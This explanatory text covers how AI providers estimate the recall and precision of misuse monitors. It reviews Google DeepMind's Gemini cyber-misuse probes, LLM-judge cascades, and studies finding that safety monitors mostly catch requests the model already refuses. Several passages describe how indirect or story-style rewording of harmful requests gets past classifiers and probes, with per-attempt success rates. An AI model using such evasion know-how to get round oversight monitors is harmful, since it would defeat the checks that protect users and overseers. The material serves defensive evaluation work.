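A provider can measure a detector's precision in live use, because analysts review the flagged cases. Recall also depends on the positives the detector missed, which are among the cases nobody reviewed.

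In the earlier example of a million sessions, the detector flags 900 of the 1,000 positives and 9,990 harmless sessions. The other 989,110 sessions contain 100 positives, or about one in 10,000. The provider knows about the 900 but would need further work to find the other 100.

Staff could audit a random sample of the unflagged sessions. In a sample of 10,000, they would find one positive on average. If they found exactly one, the estimate would be about 99 missed positives and a recall of 90%, but a recall as low as 66% would still be plausible. If they found none, which would happen about 36% of the time, they could conclude only that recall is probably above 75%. At $10 per session, the audit would cost $100,000.

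The provider can reduce the number of sessions staff must read by sampling more heavily from those that scored just below the threshold, then weighting each positive by the inverse of its group's sampling rate. However, if staff read one in 1,000 of the lowest-scoring sessions, a single positive among them adds 1,000 missed cases to the estimate, which can make it very unstable. Human readers also overlook positives when positives are rare, as the blood-cell experiment showed.

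A second option is to plant known positives, such as staged jailbreaks, in the traffic and count how many the detector catches. This also tests the rest of the process, including whether an analyst acts on the alert. But it measures recall only on cases like the planted ones. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) reports that Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier, flagged 94% of harmful requests worded bluntly and 15% of the same requests worded indirectly. A provider using this classifier could therefore measure recall near either figure, depending on how it worded its planted cases.

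The third option is to wait for reports from users, victims or outside researchers, then check whether the detector had flagged the cases at the time. If it had flagged 40 of 50 reported cases, the estimated recall is 80%. That estimate assumes that reported cases are as easy to detect as unreported ones, which is doubtful. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more thumbs-up ratings than average, so users may not report harmful conversations that they liked. Reports can also arrive months later, by which time the provider may have replaced the detector.

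### Google's probes for cyber misuse

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026) reports how a detector performs in conditions closer to live use. The researchers trained activation probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests resemble common, legitimate ones, such as asking for a security review of code.

The training set had 3,175 examples, nearly all short: 1,928 attack prompts, 1,206 ordinary prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. Each of the nine test sets differed from the training data. For example, the ordinary test prompts came from a different Google product and were all about coding. Another test set hid attack requests in prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code from public repositories.

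To choose the threshold, the researchers minimised a weighted average of error rates on separate validation data. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. They accept some false alarms on security questions because such questions are much rarer than ordinary requests.

The table compares two existing kinds of probe with the researchers' preferred new one and with Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge.

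| Test set | Averaging probe | Attention probe | New probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short coding prompts, flagged | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long coding prompts, flagged | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions, flagged | 11% | 10% | 7% | 14% |
| Harmless security conversations, flagged | 8% | 3% | 11% | 20% |
| Short attacks, missed | 14% | 10% | 9% | 9% |
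| Attacks in very long prompts, missed | 99% | 88% | 3% | 6% |
| Attacks over several turns, missed | 63% | 36% | 26% | 14% |
| Known jailbreaks, missed | 70% | 2% | 2% | 9% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories, missed | 48% | 43% | 42% | 21% |

The existing probes failed on long prompts because they average over all the tokens, which dilutes a short attack. An attention probe can give the attack's tokens more weight, but their influence still shrinks as the amount of harmless text grows.

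The new probe computes a weighted average within each window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest:

v̄_t = Σ α_j·v_j / Σ α_j, summed over the ten tokens ending at t

score = the maximum of v̄_t over all t

Here v_j is the evidence from token j and α_j is its attention weight. Harmless text elsewhere in the prompt no longer dilutes the score. But a prompt of 900,000 tokens has about 900,000 windows, and any of them could trigger a false alarm. One variant that took the maximum over single tokens flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

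An attention probe trained directly on long prompts performed about as well as the new design, missing only 1.3% of long attacks, but was 22 times as expensive to train. An automated search through about 2,500 probe designs found another that performed about as well without training on long prompts.

The false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts is still high for detecting rare misuse. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, a recall of 91% and a false-positive rate of 0.7% would give a precision of about 12%. Precision on real traffic could be higher, because the coding prompts in this test may be harder than average traffic. The researchers first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the probes were missing too many attacks. At a weight of 1, the new probe flagged only 0.21% of the coding prompts but missed 17% of short attacks, compared with 9% at a weight of 5.

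### Calling a language model only when the probe is unsure

The researchers also combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade with two thresholds. The system passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini, which makes the final decision.

This judge checks prompts that scored just below the probe's usual threshold as well as the probe's alerts, so it can recover some of the probe's misses, but not those that the probe scored very low.

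Sending about 8% of test prompts to Flash gave a lower weighted error than using the probe or Flash alone. A cheaper cascade beat Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Sending more than the optimal share made the results worse because the probe was more reliable than Flash at the extremes. These gains are uncertain because most of the confidence intervals overlap and the researchers picked the best points on the cost curve using test data. In live traffic, the share sent to Flash would also depend on how many prompts fall between the thresholds.

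Google used these findings to put misuse probes into its public Gemini products, but the researchers say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. The stories in the last row of the table came from a simple attack in which Gemini 2.5 Pro tried once to rewrite each request. Letting the attacking model learn from its failures worked no better than repeating the first attempt, but an attacker can easily repeat it many times. With an improved prompt, 26% of attempts both got past the monitor and obtained a harmful answer. If every attempt had that chance independently, ten attempts would succeed 95% of the time. The real figure would be lower because some requests are harder than others.

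### Do monitors catch what the model would answer?

A misuse monitor is useful only if it stops requests the model would otherwise answer. But most benchmarks count every harmful request equally, including those the model would refuse anyway.

Karne tested the difference with 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks. A language model wrote an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of each request, and judges and human annotators checked that the aim had not changed. Karne then sampled eight replies to each version from Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model, and counted a request as answered if at least one reply complied.

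Gemma answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer form. For 297 of these, two independent graders judged at least one answer against the original request and rated it harmful, so the indirect versions were not simply milder questions.

Karne set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The first two columns of results cover the indirect versions. The last column shows how many of the 344 requests got past both the monitor and the model.

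| Monitor | Caught, if Gemma refused | Caught, if Gemma answered | Got through, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 261 |

The first four read only the text. The probes and Latent Guard use Gemma's activations. Latent Guard compares a prompt's activations with averages for harmful and harmless examples. The probes and Latent Guard caught about as many refused requests as the best text monitors but far fewer of the requests that were answered.

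Ordinary recall can be high even when a monitor misses many of the requests the model answers. Llama Guard 3 caught 94% of the blunt requests, but Gemma refused nearly all of those, so adding the monitor would have reduced the number of answered requests from 12 to 6. On the indirect versions, it would have reduced the number from 340 to about 326.

Combining monitors helped little because they tended to miss the same requests. Of the 21 possible pairs, 15 missed requests together more often than chance would predict. With a shared limit of 1% false alarms, only one pair did better than the best single monitor, missing 133 requests instead of 153.

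The title of Karne's paper somewhat overstates the case against monitors. The best monitor stopped more than half of the 344 requests that Gemma answered, a substantial gain. The main results also come from one model, though they held on a second, and a request counted as answered even if Gemma refused it seven times out of eight.

Karne suggests that models and monitors both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. To test this, Karne shifted Qwen3Guard's activations by the average difference between indirect and blunt requests, leaving the text unchanged. Qwen3Guard then flagged 100% of answered requests, up from 26%. With a shift computed only from harmless requests, it flagged 96%, so bluntness alone could change whether it flagged a request.

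Training on all three versions of 450 harmful requests raised Qwen3Guard's recall on unseen answered requests from 24% to 98%, but the guard then flagged 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording. Adding three versions of 450 harmless prompts cut this to 1.1% but also lowered recall to 89%. The guard still flagged 9% of harmless prompts containing alarming words, up from 0.4%.

Karne also added safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, a common remedy for false alarms. Average recall on 24 other benchmarks fell from 55% to 44%, about its level before training. The added prompts were mostly indirect, so the guard learned to associate indirect wording with safe prompts. Developers who add such prompts should include each style of wording in both the harmful and the safe examples.

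### Comparing monitors with refusal at the same false-alarm rate

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) treats a model's refusals as a detector. A model that refuses a prompt has in effect flagged it, so a monitor should beat the recall and false-positive rate of those refusals.

The researchers tested 38 activation-based detectors on 15 open models, using 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts. The prompts were worded so that harmful ones looked harmless and harmless ones looked harmful. For example, some harmful requests came with a persuasive justification, and some harmless ones contained violent words. The median model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. For each model, they set every detector's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model had refused.

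| Detector | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Latent Guard, at the end of the user's request | 23% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 44% |
| Linear probe, at the end of the request | 31% |
| Classifier based on word counts | 24% |
| Classifier based on a sentence encoder | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |

Where the monitor reads the activations made a large difference. At the end of the user's request, when the model has read everything, Latent Guard did worse than refusal in 13 of the 15 models and better in none. Just before the reply, it did better in 12 and worse in none, with a median gain of 7 points. (The gap between the medians in the table is larger because they come from different models.)

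Mishra and colleagues then asked whether the gain came from a separate judgment of harm or from the model's own plan to refuse. They took pairs of models, A and B, and looked only at prompts that one refused and the other answered. Let π_AB be the probability that A's monitor scores a prompt that A refused above one that A answered, and let π_BA be the same for B. The test is

Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

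Π is zero if the two monitors give the same scores, because a ranking that fits A's refusals must then contradict B's by the same amount. It is positive if each monitor follows its own model's decisions. On a separate set of prompts, Π was 0.04 for Latent Guard at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. It was 0.45 for the probability that the model's reply would begin with a typical refusal word.

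The monitor that beat refusal was therefore largely detecting the model's decision to refuse. It could still do better than refusal because it measured how close the model came to refusing, whereas the model either refuses or does not. But the monitor cannot be relied on to catch a request that the model is fully willing to answer.

Part of the gain also came from identifying refusals by searching replies for set phrases. The researchers audited 135 replies to harmful prompts that this method counted as answers, and only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial answers, sanitised answers or refusals in different words. The monitor did flag some genuine compliance, in three or four of 12 replies whose openings the researchers read.

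Monitors that read the end of the request sometimes outperformed the models' own refusals. Models refused only 4.7% of harmful requests that came with a persuasive justification, and most activation-based detectors caught more, up to 26%. Some probes trained on 500 to 2,000 examples per class also did much better than refusal when the researchers set the threshold using only harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a plan to "assassinate procrastination". But at that threshold, the linear probe flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, while the models refused 4%.

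Llama Guard 3 beat refusal on nine of the 15 models and did worse on two, but it was the weakest monitor in Karne's study. The two results don't contradict each other, because the studies used different prompts and permitted different false-alarm rates. A provider therefore has to compare a monitor with its own model's refusals, at its own threshold.

Both studies suggest a simple addition to a misuse benchmark. The developer can sample several replies to each harmful prompt, label them, and report recall separately for the prompts the model answers. For agents, the equivalent is recall on planted instructions that the agent obeys, which Kale and Vishwanath measured.

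### What a benchmark result does support

OpenAI's mental health tests allow a rare comparison between benchmark results and estimates from live traffic. All the figures compare an updated GPT-5 with the version released in August 2025.

| Area | Fall in bad answers on the benchmark | Estimated fall in live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% |
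| Emotional reliance | 94% | About 80% |

The benchmark figures are calculated from the share of answers that met OpenAI's standards. The benchmark correctly showed that the model had improved in all three areas, but the size of the improvement differed by as much as 24 points.

A curated benchmark can mispredict even whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which are real prompts chosen because earlier models mishandled them, with recent conversations sampled at random. They cut each sampled conversation off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. In the 13 cases where the live rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, Challenging Prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change in 7 and the sampled conversations in 12.

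The sampled conversations also gave estimates of the failure rate, usually within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, where the forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences between the test environment and the live one, not to a change in what users asked. Researchers outside OpenAI can try a similar approach with public conversations, as OpenAI did with about 100,000 from WildChat, though it warns that older conversations may not bring out the failures current users encounter.

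A bad benchmark result is often more informative than a good one. If a probe misses 99% of attacks in very long prompts, it is unsuitable for such prompts, however rare attacks are. Catching 97% of them is weaker evidence that the probe is suitable, because the benchmark tests only one way of hiding an attack in code and attackers can look for others.

A good benchmark result supports a claim about cases like those in the test. For example, a Google probe caught 91% of short attack prompts written or selected by experts, at a threshold that flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts. A provider could use that result to choose this probe over one that did worse on the same prompts, or to check that a later version is no worse. The provider could not infer that the probe catches 91% of the cyber misuse in its traffic.

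The false-alarm rate is easier to estimate for live use, because a provider can measure it on a random sample of its own recent traffic. The provider can also run a new detector for a week without acting on its flags, to see how many alerts to expect and, after analysts review them, how many are correct.
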